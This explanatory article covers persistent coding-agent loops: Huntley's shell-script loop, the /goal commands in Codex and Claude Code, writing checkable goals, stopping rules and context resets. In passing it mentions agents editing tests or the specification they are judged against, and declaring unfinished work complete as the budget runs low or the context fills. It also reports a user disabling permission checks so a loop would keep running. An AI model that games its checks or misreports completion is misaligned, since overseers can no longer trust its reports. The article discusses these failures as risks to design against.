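# Persistent coding-agent loops: verification, permission boundaries and running costs

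## What a coding-agent loop is and how one runs

A coding-agent loop is a small program that starts an AI coding agent on a codebase, waits for it to finish, and starts it again. It repeats this with little or no human attention until the software meets a stated goal or the loop reaches a limit. Developers have used such loops to build a compiler from scratch and to clean up a messy web front end, sometimes while they slept. The technique spread among programmers in the second half of 2025, and by mid-May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each built a version of it into their coding tools.

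A coding agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and vendors generally charge by the token. It can take only a limited number of tokens into account at once, and this limit is called its context window. Text outside the window has no effect on the output, so any earlier work the model needs must be put back in.

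A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and carries out its actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. The model can't change a file on its own. When its output contains a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file" or "run this command", the harness performs the action and adds the result to the context window.

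### Two loops, one inside the other

Every coding agent already contains a loop. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex calls the model, carries out the file reads, edits and commands in its output, and calls the model again until the task is complete or the user cancels. An agent fixing a failing test might read the test and the function it tests, change a line, run the test, read the new error and change another line. The files and error messages it reads pile up in the context window. In a long session, the harness may make room through compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary.

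This inner cycle normally ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs something from the user. The agent then stops and waits, but the outer loop starts it again without waiting for a person. Each start-to-finish session of the agent inside the outer loop is called a run.

People use the word "loop" for both the agent's inner cycle and the outer loop that prompts it. The confusion got worse in June 2026, when people began repeating a slogan that programmers should stop prompting their agents and design loops that prompt them. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes the inner cycle, which comes with the harness, from the outer loop, which a person designs and hands to the harness.

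### Huntley's one line

The best-known outer loop is a single line of shell script. Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named it after the dim, cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. The programmer Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, saw him present the idea to about fifteen people at a meetup in June 2025 and dates the blog post to July. The line then read:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done
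```

`while :` starts an endless loop. `cat PROMPT.md` prints a file of instructions, and the vertical bar feeds that text to Amp, a coding agent from the company Sourcegraph. When Amp exits, `done` sends the shell back to the start of the loop. Huntley's post now uses Claude Code instead of Amp, but the idea is the same. Each run gets the same instructions and begins with an empty conversation.

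Suppose a developer has begun a small library of date functions and wants thirty of them by morning. Before going to bed she talks through the requirements with the agent and has it write them down in a folder called `specs`, one function per file. Huntley makes his specifications in much the same way, with a long conversation first and no code. Another file, `fix_plan.md`, lists the functions still missing, in order of priority, and `AGENT.md` explains how to build and test the library. Her `PROMPT.md`, a much shortened cousin of Huntley's, contains this:

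```text
Study specs/, fix_plan.md and AGENT.md.
Pick the most important missing function and write it.
Search the code first. It may already exist.
Test what you wrote. When the tests pass,
update fix_plan.md and commit.
```

The seventh run starts at two in the morning. The agent has a fresh context and only the prompt and the files to work from, so it reads those first. Without being told to, it picks `add_months`, which adds a number of months to a date, from near the top of the plan. Huntley insists that the agent choose the item itself and that it choose only one. He assumes a context window of about 170,000 tokens and finds that results get worse as the window fills. He admits that rereading the specifications in every run is wasteful, but he accepts this to keep each session short.

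Next the agent searches the library for an existing `add_months`. Huntley describes a common failure in which the text search misses existing code, so the agent concludes that it doesn't exist and writes a second version. His remedy is the line in the prompt that tells the agent not to assume the code is missing.

The agent writes the function and a test for it, then runs the test. If the test adds one month to 31 January and the function returns 31 February, the test fails, the harness puts the error into the context window, and the inner cycle continues until the test passes. Huntley also has his agents write down next to each test why it matters. An agent in a later run won't have the reasoning that produced the test, and without a note it has little basis for choosing between repairing a failing test and deleting it.

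When the test passes, the agent crosses `add_months` off the plan and adds any bugs it found along the way. It then commits the changed files, which saves a snapshot of them in the project's version history that anyone can return to later. After the commit, the agent exits. The shell goes back to `while` and starts the eighth run with the same prompt and the updated plan.

An overnight run may produce thirty functions or a library that doesn't build. Huntley tells his readers to expect broken builds from time to time, including some that further runs can't repair. The operator then either discards everything since the last good commit or writes new prompts to rescue the work. Once, his compiler produced so many errors that the list alone filled Claude's context window, so he gave the list to Gemini, Google's model, and had it write a repair plan.

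All this is one enthusiast's account of his own project, a programming language called CURSED, and he doesn't strictly follow his own rule of one item per run. The building prompt he published asks for the ten most important items in each run. It also allows up to 500 subagents (extra model sessions that take on work from the main one) in parallel, though only one of them may build and test. He says the one-item rule can relax as a project matures. He would never use the technique on an existing codebase, but expects it to get a new one about 90% done.

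### The parts of a loop

Macedo divides a coding-agent loop into five parts and a memory. The trigger, which starts the loop, can be a person, a clock or an event such as a newly proposed code change. The goal is what should be true at the end, execution is the agent's work, and verification is a check on the result. The stopping rule ends the loop in one of several states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted (out of budget). He insists that an error or an empty budget never counts as success. The memory stays on disk because the conversation does not carry over between runs.

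In the date library example, the trigger is the developer's command at bedtime, the goal is thirty working functions, the verification is the tests, and the memory is the plan, the specifications and the commits. There is no stopping rule. Even if all thirty functions exist by four o'clock, the shell will keep starting agents, each with instructions to find the most important missing thing, until somebody interrupts it. Dex reports that Huntley uses the word "overbaking" for what happens when a loop is left on too long and produces strange extras such as post-quantum cryptography. Huntley's own practice is to watch the output as it streams past, decide when to stop the loop, and often delete the plan when it has gone off course.

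Macedo classified by hand the fifty loops in a public catalogue called the Loop Library and found that 74% have named end states. Automatic triggers and durable memory were less well developed. He read the catalogue entries but didn't run the loops, so his figures describe how people design loops but don't measure how well the loops work.

Macedo's most useful contribution is probably his rule that the result of one run must change what the next one does, which distinguishes a loop from a prompt on a timer. Huntley's line meets this rule even though the prompt never changes, because each run leaves its results in files that the next one reads. The seventh run struck `add_months` off the plan, so the eighth picks something else. If the seventh had left a bug and noted it in the plan, the eighth might have started with that bug. Macedo wouldn't use the word "loop" for a script that works through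 the thirty specification files in order and gives each one to a new agent. The script could also produce thirty functions, but it would hand over the eighth file in the same way whether the seventh attempt had passed its tests or broken the build.

Vendors define loops more broadly. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines them as agents that repeat cycles of work until they meet a stop condition, and it includes work that starts on a timer, such as summarizing Slack messages every morning. Under Macedo's rule, this is a scheduled prompt, because one day's summary doesn't affect the next. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude checks a proposed code change every five minutes, answers reviewers' comments and repairs failing tests. That example meets Macedo's rule, since a failed repair changes what the agent has to do at the next check.

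A process that runs only once a night can also count as a loop. Dex once spent about an hour writing coding standards for a web front end, half of it with a colleague, then let a loop rework the code for six hours. The colleague's team mostly liked the result but never merged it, because it conflicted with other work done on the same files in the meantime. He now schedules such loops to run once a night and merges one small change in the morning. Each night's agent checks the code against the standards after the previous night's agent has improved it, so the loop still has feedback from one run to the next.

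### From shell script to built-in command

Anthropic released an official Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code in December 2025. The plugin used a stop hook, a piece of code that Claude Code runs whenever the agent tries to finish, to send the agent back to work. Dex tried it and was disappointed, because Dex saw the purpose of the technique as being to "carve off small bits of work into independent context windows", not to run forever.

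On 30 April 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that OpenAI had added a `/goal` command to Codex, and called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* confirms that 0.128.0 was the first version with goals. The feature was experimental at first. Version 0.133.0 turned it on by default, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.133*, dates that release to 21 May. Claude Code got its own `/goal` between those two Codex releases, in version 2.1.139, according to Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026).

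In both tools the user types `/goal` and a condition, such as "every function in `specs` exists and all tests pass" for the date library. The agent works until it would normally hand control back to the user, which completes one turn. The two tools differ in what they do next.

Codex waits until the session is idle and the user has no message queued. If the goal is still active and within its budget, Codex adds a prompt that restates the objective and instructs the model to check it against concrete evidence, such as test results and changed files, before declaring the work complete. The same model that did the work decides whether it is complete. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear the goal. When the budget runs out, Codex has the model summarize its progress and any remaining obstacles, and OpenAI states explicitly that this doesn't count as completion. If the model makes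 no tool calls in a turn started by this prompt, Codex holds back the next such turn so that the agent doesn't keep running without doing anything.

In Claude Code, a second model instance, the evaluator, judges whether the goal has been met. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to this small, fast model after each turn, and the model returns one of three verdicts. "Met" clears the goal. "Impossible" also clears it and records a failure. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the evaluator's reason as guidance. The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can use a test result only if the working agent ran the test and the output appears in the conversation. A developer who wants a program to decide instead can write a stop hook that runs a script. Anthropic has since added automatic retries in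 interactive sessions for errors that tend to clear up by themselves, such as an overloaded server. If three retries fail, the goal pauses.

Willison's comparison with Ralph fits the purpose of these commands better than their mechanism. `/goal` repeats turns, and the conversation carries over from one turn to the next. OpenAI deliberately ties a goal to a single session so that the agent still has access to the files it read and the output it saw. Huntley deliberately discards that context after every run. Dex's complaint about the plugin therefore applies to both commands, and someone who wants a fresh context for each of the thirty date functions still needs an outer loop like the shell line.

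A persistent objective also leaves open whether the result is right, what the agent can damage and how much the loop costs to run. Huntley was a month into CURSED before he noticed that his specification defined one keyword in two contradictory ways, and he considers much of the work done in the meantime wasted. His prompt tells the agent to send its commits to a remote repository without supervision, and Dex found that Anthropic's plugin kept stopping unless he switched off Claude Code's permission checks. Until version 0.132.0, released on 20 May 2026, OpenAI's goals could keep looping and using tokens after they hit a usage limit or repeatedly met the same obstacle.

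## Writing a goal the loop can check, and deciding when it stops

Huntley's contradictory keyword remained for a month because every run worked from the specification, and no run could compare the specification with what he wanted, which was in his head. Anyone who leaves a loop alone overnight has the same problem and must turn what they want into something a program can accept or reject. This involves four stages. The intention is what the person wants, and the specification is the written statement of what the software must do. Acceptance criteria are the conditions under which the person will call the work done. The check is the program that tests those conditions and returns yes or no.

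### From "make search faster" to a check

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a developer to make search faster. That request is useless as a goal for a loop, because an agent could meet it by shaving off a millisecond or by instantly returning an empty page. The developer asks what prompted the request and learns that customers wait two seconds for results at lunchtime and that some of them leave. The owner's intention, then, is to keep customers from giving up while they wait.

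She writes a specification. Under lunchtime load, the server must return the first page of results within 200 milliseconds for nearly every search, the results must stay the same as today, and a changed price must show up within a minute. A program can't judge "nearly every", so the acceptance criteria need numbers. She records 2,000 searches from one lunchtime and requires 95% of them to finish in under 200 milliseconds when a script replays them at the same pace. Engineers call this measure the 95th percentile, or p95. The first ten results of each search must match today's, and the existing tests must pass. Her checks are those tests and two scripts, `bench-search` for speed and `compare-results` for matching results.

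OpenAI advises putting six things into a Codex goal: the outcome, the evidence that proves it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report a blocker. Hers could read:

```text
/goal Bring p95 search time below 200 ms, verified by
./bench-search, while ./compare-results and the test suite
keep passing. Change only files under search/. After each
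attempt, record what changed, what the benchmark showed and
what to try next. If the benchmark won't run or no sensible
option is left, stop and report what is in the way.
```

OpenAI's example is a checkout service that has to get below 120 milliseconds with its tests passing. Improving from 180 to 135 milliseconds doesn't complete the goal, and neither does getting below 120 with a failing test.

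The shop's goal is far better than the original request, but it has lost something at every stage. The owner may have meant that customers take too long to find a product because the top results are poor, in which case faster searches won't help. The 95% threshold lets 100 of the 2,000 searches take any amount of time, and those could all come from the shop's largest customers. The specification includes a condition about prices, but none of the checks tests it. An agent could store the answer to every search and reuse it for an hour. The benchmark would speed up and the results would match, but customers would see old prices.

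In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. In his example, a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically write the first version without asking which one the user wants.

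One remedy is to ask the user about such cases. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates, and the approved examples remain as tests. In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method suits loops well because the user answers the questions before the loop begins its long unattended run.

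### How narrow the goal should be

A goal can be too narrow as well as too vague. OpenAI warns that "fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the real fault lies in another component, while "improve the whole system" gives the agent nothing to check against. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company used Codex to search open-source projects such as Rust, curl and zlib for bugs. One of the company's worst goals was "find bugs in" followed by the name of the project. It didn't define when the work was finished, so the model kept running and reported bugs with no real-world impact.

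The engineers also wrote a goal that was too specific. They gave Codex the exact root cause of a known bug and asked for variants of it, and Codex found none. When they cut the description to one sentence about the class of bug, it found many. They reported nine, and the projects had fixed three by the time of writing. Another goal asked for both bugs and broad coverage of the zlib code, and Codex produced plenty of one and little of the other. The engineers then had Codex pick the five most promising parts of the code and gave each part its own session, plus one session that could look anywhere, which worked "drastically better".

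They advise describing the outcome at length and saying very little about how to reach it. They let Codex draft the goal, then have it look for ways an agent could satisfy the wording without doing the work. This advice comes from experience on a joint project with OpenAI, without a controlled comparison, but the failures they report are specific enough to be useful.

### When the specification itself is wrong

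A user can get the wrong list of numbers because of a fault in the specification, the code or the tests. Say her list repeats the number 2 and she wanted 1, 3, 4. If the specification asks for one copy of each number, the agent writes code that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, the tests based on the specification pass, and the loop reports success. More runs won't help, because the code and tests both match the specification. If the specification is right but the code keeps the 2, a test with this list fails and the next run can repair the code, which is what loops are made for. But if the only test uses a list with no repeated numbers, the same faulty code passes. The remedy in that case is to add a test with a repeated number, and the specification needs no change.

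Huntley ran into trouble because his specification for the lexer, the part of a compiler that splits source code into keywords, names and symbols, defined the keyword in two incompatible ways. If one run followed one definition, the next could "correct" the code to match the other. Huntley now uses his building prompt to instruct the agent to update the specifications when it finds inconsistencies in them, particularly around types and lexical tokens.

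That line might have saved him weeks, but it also lets the agent change the goal it is checked against. When the code and the specification disagree, the agent can resolve the mismatch by changing either one. In *Loop Engineering: Optimizing Code Generation and Verification*, Bradley Gibbs (2026) argues that the builder should not be allowed to change the evaluator's checks and expected results. The same reasoning applies to the specification. An agent could safely propose a correction and leave the decision to a person.

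A contradiction in a specification is relatively easy to find, because a careful reader can spot it in the text. But a consistent specification can still describe something nobody wanted, and Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

However, one can test a specification before any code exists. Lahiri uses two measures, both based on examples of inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all of them. Its completeness is the fraction of wrong outputs it rejects when they replace the correct ones. If it rejects 45 of 50 wrong outputs, its completeness is 0.9.

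Expert reviewers rated one AI-written specification for finding the common elements of two lists as strong. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats, but an empty list meets both conditions whatever the inputs. An automated completeness test exposed the gap, and the fix was to require that an element be in the result exactly when it is in both lists. Such a test still needs someone who knows what the program should do to supply the correct outputs, and the incorrect outputs used in the test have to resemble mistakes that programs really make.

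### 717,725 lines and no test for the new behaviour

Some changes introduce behaviour that no existing test describes. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, describes one such change to a coding agent that runs inside the VS Code editor. He wrote and maintains its 717,725 lines of code alone. Closing the panel of a running session killed the agent's work, and a memory fault sometimes turned the panel grey. Abenhaïm wanted to be able to close the panel, reopen it and find the session still running, with no text lost or repeated. The surrounding code relied throughout on a panel staying open until the request ended.

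His agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a specification from his request and one further exchange, and Abenhaïm skimmed it. The agent then compared the specification with the source code in 14 separate sessions and made about 85 corrections, while the specification's scope grew from 110 to 160 files. The agent found nothing to correct in the fourteenth session, so Abenhaïm froze the specification. When asked to implement it all at once, the agent declined on the grounds that a half-finished change would leave the code inconsistent. It then implemented the specification in three steps, which took less than two and a half hours. Over 17 verification cycles, fresh sessions compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two cycles in a row found nothing to correct. The change touched 189 files, and the whole operation, including some preparatory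 work, took three days and cost $2,430 in model charges.

The same model wrote the specification and the code and audited both. No person reviewed the code. Abenhaïm first ran the program after the seventeenth cycle and saw no bug then or in about thirty later sessions. The project's older unit tests showed no regression, but they couldn't be used to check the new behaviour. He built the tool, carried out the work and reported the result, and his company distributes the tool. He acknowledges these limits and the lack of any comparison with another agent or method. He has also published more than 1,500 pages of logs, and anyone can download the program and try closing a panel. The case makes it credible that the procedure can work, but a failure rate can't be estimated from a single success reported by an interested party.

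The correction counts over the 17 verification cycles were 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0. They fell overall, but far from steadily. If Abenhaïm had stopped after cycle 14, when the count had been three or four for five cycles, he would have missed ten corrections in the next cycle. Macedo recommends requiring several successes in a row to guard against one lucky pass, and Abenhaïm's rule of stopping after two consecutive cycles without corrections does this.

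Two empty cycles are still weaker evidence than they seem. If an audit has a 50% chance of finding a particular deviation from the specification, two independent audits will both miss it 25% of the time. If the chance is 20%, they will both miss it 64% of the time. Sessions of the same model probably aren't independent, and if the model can't recognise a certain kind of mistake, every audit will miss it.

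The falling counts are decent evidence that the code came to match the specification, but they don't show whether the specification was right or covered everything that mattered. The final audit found nothing to correct, yet the finished change touched 29 more files than the specification had listed. After the release, Abenhaïm also revised a decision about the interface. An audit against a frozen specification couldn't have caught this, because it depended on what he wanted. The thirty sessions of ordinary use, though few, are better evidence of whether the program does what he wanted.

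### Five ways for a loop to end

Macedo's five terminal states look like this for the search goal:

| State | In the search example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Success | All checks pass on the same version of the code | Stop and hand over the change |
| Nothing to do | The first measurement is already 140 ms | Stop without changing anything |
| Blocked | The benchmark can't reach its database | Stop and name what is missing |
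| Stalled | Three runs in a row end near 310 ms | Stop, or start again with another plan |
| Budget exhausted | The money runs out at 230 ms | Stop, save the work and report it as unfinished |

An agent needs evidence to tell these states apart. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests whether agents act on that evidence. In one task, the agent receives a false report that empty input crashes the program. It should confirm that the code has no such fault and point out that the report doesn't match the code. In another, the agent can repair the fault but can't read the test files, so it should keep the repair and report that verification is incomplete. In a third, a Git command fails once and works on the second attempt, and the agent should carry on. The researchers mark the first step at which the agent has enough evidence to know which state it is in, then look at what it does afterwards. They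 record runs ended by the budget separately from runs the agent chose to end.

The failed Git command is why a loop shouldn't be declared blocked too quickly. An open agent toolkit documented on docs.rs lets the agent mark a goal as blocked only after the same condition has recurred for at least three consecutive turns. But Anthropic's Claude Code clears a goal immediately if the credit balance is empty or the model isn't available, since another attempt would fail in the same way.

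Stalls are harder to recognise because a stalled agent looks busy. The simplest detectors check for exact repetition. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder when the agent has made the same tool call with identical arguments five times in a row, and it ends the run after eight identical failing calls. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses a similar set of fixed rules, which need no model and use no tokens. When a command has failed twice in the same way, the harness points this out and tells the agent to try something else. Such rules rarely flag an agent that isn't stalled, but an agent can avoid triggering them by changing one character in each attempt.

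*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) counts turns that leave no lasting change in the project's files or other shared work, but it ends a run only if the agent also repeats the same response six times. An agent may have good reason to spend many turns reading or waiting for a long job, so a stricter rule would end some of the most expensive and useful runs. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a simple rule to flag agents that may be stuck. A model then reviews a digest of the last 24 actions and decides whether the agent is really stuck, with instructions to let it continue if there is any sign of progress.

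These detectors watch the turns within a run, so they would miss a stall across runs. In a loop that gives each run a fresh context, ten runs could each try a new idea and leave search at 310 milliseconds. The outer loop therefore needs its own record of progress. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests counting passing tests or finished subtasks, and declaring a stall if the count hasn't improved after a set number of steps. For the search goal, a script could save the p95 after every run and stop the loop when three runs fail to beat the best result by more than the benchmark's normal variation. Choosing the number of runs is hard, because Abenhaïm's ten late corrections are a reason not to stop too early, but every additional run costs money.

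A budget limit stops any loop that the other rules fail to stop, but it measures spending, not the state of the code. If running out of budget counted as success, a loop with a budget of zero would always succeed. A script that merges successful work would also merge the half-finished search change, and the next run would cross it off the plan. The agent may be inclined to call unfinished work complete as the budget runs low, so the toolkit on docs.rs explicitly forbids marking a goal complete for that reason.

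Claude Code makes it easy to confuse running out of tries with reaching the goal. Anthropic suggests goals such as a score of at least 90 in Lighthouse, a tool that grades web pages, with the addition "stop after 5 tries". The limit is part of the condition that the evaluator judges, and none of its three verdicts (met, not yet met, impossible) means that the tries ran out. A goal that ends after the fifth try with a score of 84 may therefore be recorded in the transcript as achieved. A developer who wants to act on the result automatically should rerun the measurement outside the session and use that result.

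### Goals that don't suit a loop

A one-line edit or a simple question needs only an ordinary prompt. "Make this better" gives a loop no condition for stopping, and "refactor this code" isn't much better unless the developer states the expected result and the tests that must keep passing. OpenAI also advises against using a goal for a loose list of unrelated tasks. Macedo excludes matters of pure taste, work where feedback wouldn't change the next action, and loops that cost more than they bring in.

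He also excludes new projects whose direction is still unclear, while Huntley uses loops only for new projects. These positions are compatible because Huntley settles the direction in a long conversation before the first run. His lost month suggests that such a conversation can leave more undecided than it seems to, and that it is worth comparing the early results with the original intention before letting the loop continue.

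Searches for something that may not exist are an awkward case. Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and writes into the goal that the agent must keep looking, which makes sense in heavily audited code where a superficial search will find nothing. But if the code has no bug of the kind described, the agent can't meet that goal, and the loop will run until it stalls or uses up its budget. For its work on Rust, the company gave every session three possible outcomes, one of which was that no variant of the original bug had turned up. A search that can end that way is still a reasonable job for a loop, as long as the people reading the result understand that one search finding nothing doesn't prove the code is clean.

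## Starting each run with fresh context

An agent's conversation grows as it works on a bug, and the harness resends all of it to the model at each step. Huntley throws the conversation away after every run, while the `/goal` commands in Codex and Claude Code keep it. The better choice depends on how well the model performs with a long conversation and how much of the work is already saved in files.

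### How a long session gets worse

If one session writes all thirty functions in the date library, then by the twentieth the agent's context window holds nineteen finished functions, their test output, an early version of `add_months` that returned 31 February, and perhaps an abandoned theory about leap years. Almost none of this helps with the twentieth function, and some of it can do harm, since the agent could mistake the old `add_months` for the current one.

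"Context rot" is the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. *Tokalator* (2026) summarises the evaluation that introduced the term, in which the 18 models tested performed worse with longer input, even on simple tasks. The decline was uneven, and distracting text made it steeper.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites LongCodeU, a 2025 test of how well nine models understand long code, across eight kinds of task. Performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the vendors advertised context windows of 128,000 to one million. LongCodeU only tests comprehension, so the 32,000-token figure doesn't apply directly to an agent that can search files and run tests. Huntley noticed a drop in Claude 3.7 only at about 150,000 tokens, out of an advertised 200,000, but that is one user's impression.

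The problem looks milder in measurements of agents at work. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* tested four models with context windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens and compared five ways of handling old context, including doing nothing. The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real faults reported in open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench, which uses jobs done from the command line. Managing the context helped most when the window was small, mainly because a run without it ended in an error once the window overflowed. With it, the agents worked for longer but in much the same way. The harness removed old text only when the conversation approached the limit, so the study doesn't show what clearing it earlier would do.

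An agent can also have too little context. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much recent history two coding agents kept as full text. Both agents solved substantially fewer tasks when this setting was lowered to 1 or 0. Raising it from 3 to 8 increased the number of solved tasks from 68 to 72 for one agent and from 111 to 115 for the other. Differences this small may be chance, since each figure comes from a single run and the first agent did best at 4, with 76.

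Some models also start wrapping up before the work is finished when they get near the limit. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* calls this "context anxiety". It is worse for a loop than an overflow, because an overflow produces an error message that the harness can catch, while an early finish looks the same as a completed task. The date library might end up with only 22 functions and a closing message that presents it as complete.

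Asking the model to manage its own context isn't a reliable fix either. *CTXAgent* (2026) cites a study in which models given a compaction tool didn't recognise, without prompting, when their context had degraded. According to the study, stronger models might need less help.

### Keep the conversation, summarise it or start again

A loop can continue in one growing session, compact the conversation when it gets long, or end the session and hand over to a new one through files.

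| Method | What survives | What disappears | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One growing session | The whole conversation | Nothing, until the window is full | The window overflows, old text misleads the model, or the agent finishes early |
| Compaction | A summary, recent material and the files | Most tool output and any detail the summary omits | The summary drops a constraint or turns a guess into a fact |
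| Full reset with a handoff | Files, commits and written notes | All reasoning that nobody wrote down | The notes are missing or wrong |

Claude Code compacts a conversation by having the model write a summary that preserves architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*. The agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. A lighter method, elision, replaces old tool output with a short stub and leaves the rest unchanged. In the harness study, the most efficient approach was to elide first and summarise only if the conversation was still too long.

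*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent usage, found that only 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction (18.4% for Codex and 4.5% for Claude). But those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each, and the most extreme had 33 or more. An overnight loop that runs in one session is likely to need compaction too.

The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a harness that waits for the context window to fill leaves stale text in use for many steps, while one that compacts on a fixed schedule may do so mid-subtask and erase something the agent still needs. Huntley's rule of one item per run largely avoids the second problem, because each run ends just after a commit, when the conversation holds little that the next run needs.

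In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much interrupting a task partway reduces an agent's success rate. The coding part used 96 tasks that an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had solved in all three attempts. They cut one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the conversation to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed. It solved about 74% of the tasks on average, and 81% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary.

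They also tried leaving out the summary, so the agent had only the task and the part-finished code, which is close to a reset without handoff notes. For comparison, they had the agent start again from the original code.

| Point of the cut | Original code, no summary | Part-finished code, no summary | Part-finished code with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
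| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The code alone preserves much of the progress. Adding the summary made no difference at the first cut, but at the later cuts it raised success by about 14 percentage points, or four or five tasks out of roughly 32. By then the agent had presumably ruled out some explanations and made some decisions that a reader couldn't recover from the code. Agents tended to repeat work until they ran out of actions when a summary omitted these, and to stop too early when it presented a tentative finding as settled.

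Resets work better for coding than for most other work because coding leaves its results on disk. In the web research part of the benchmark, where the agent's findings exist mostly in the conversation, success fell from 52.9% at the first cut to 34.6% at the last.

These figures measure only the harm from forgetting. The original coding runs averaged 8,800 tokens, far too short for context rot to be much of a problem, so they can't show how much a clean start helps. Restarting without new information also doesn't repair mistakes already in the code.

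### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented handoff. Anthropic's engineers asked Claude to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website, over many sessions. Even Opus 4.5 fell short of a production-quality application when it had compaction and only a short prompt.

Early on, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half written. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in the project, an agent would see that a lot was working and declare the job done too early.

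The remedy was to give the first session a different job from the others. Anthropic calls the first one the initializer agent and the rest coding agents, but they all use the same tools and harness and differ only in the user's opening prompt.

The initializer sets up the project without writing any features. It creates a script that starts the application (`init.sh`), a log (`claude-progress.txt`) and a first commit. It also expands the short request into a list of more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it and a field that records whether it passes. Every feature is initially marked as failing, so later agents can see how much is missing.

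A coding agent first checks which folder it is in, then reads the log, the recent commits and the feature list. It starts the application and tests the basic functions in a browser, such as opening a chat and getting an answer. If an earlier session left something broken, the agent repairs that first. Then it picks one unfinished feature, builds it, tests it in the browser the way a user would, marks it as passing, commits the code and updates the log.

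Anthropic stores the list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text file. In the prompt, Anthropic tells the agents to change only the pass field and strongly warns them against deleting or editing tests. An agent with write access to the file can still break these instructions.

For the date library, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "add_months keeps to the end of the month",
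  "steps": [
    "Add one month to 31 January 2026",
    "Verify that the result is 28 February 2026"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

A later run would also need a note that neither the list nor the code supplies:

```text
add_months: first tried adding 30 days per month. Wrong for
February. Now changes the month and trims the day if needed.
The 31 January test protects the trimming. Keep it.
Leap years not tested yet.
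```

The note records failed attempts, the reasons for tests and known gaps. Anthropic's *long running Claude*, on scientific computing, particularly stresses recording failed attempts, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. Its example note says that one method for solving an equation was unsuitable and names its replacement. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both Anthropic employees, recommend a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bug turned up, what it changed and whether that worked. They also recommend a separate description of the repository, so that a new session doesn't have to work out the structure from the files.

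Anthropic reports that the browser tests improved performance dramatically and that the notes saved time previously spent guessing. But the post gives no success rates and no results with individual parts removed, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the resets, the feature list or the tests. It also leaves open whether one general agent works better than several specialised ones.

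### When the plan file is wrong

An agent that starts with fresh context has no information about the project except what it reads, so it has little reason to doubt a mistaken note. UT Austin's *coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides, warns that stale instructions mislead every future session and advises deleting them.

If `fix_plan.md` wrongly lists `add_months` as missing, a run may write a second version. If the plan lists it as finished when it is broken, later runs will skip it until a test fails, which is a good reason to test the basic functions at the start of each session. A mistaken design decision is worse, because thirty runs can all follow it and build on each other's work.

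Huntley treats the plan as disposable because the agent can recreate it from the specifications and the code. In his planning prompt, he warns the agent that the plan "may be incorrect" and tells it to compare the source code with the specifications, look for placeholders and write a new list in order of priority.

A feature list is harder to replace because it states what the software must do. Anthropic's rule against editing it stops an agent from removing a requirement that it failed to meet, but also preserves bad requirements. Wilson says the initializer could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. Anthropic later told its planning agent to describe the product and the broad technical design but leave out the details, since an early error in the details would spread through everything built afterwards. It seems right to keep the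 requirements fixed unless a person changes them, and to let the agents revise the order of work and the technical details.

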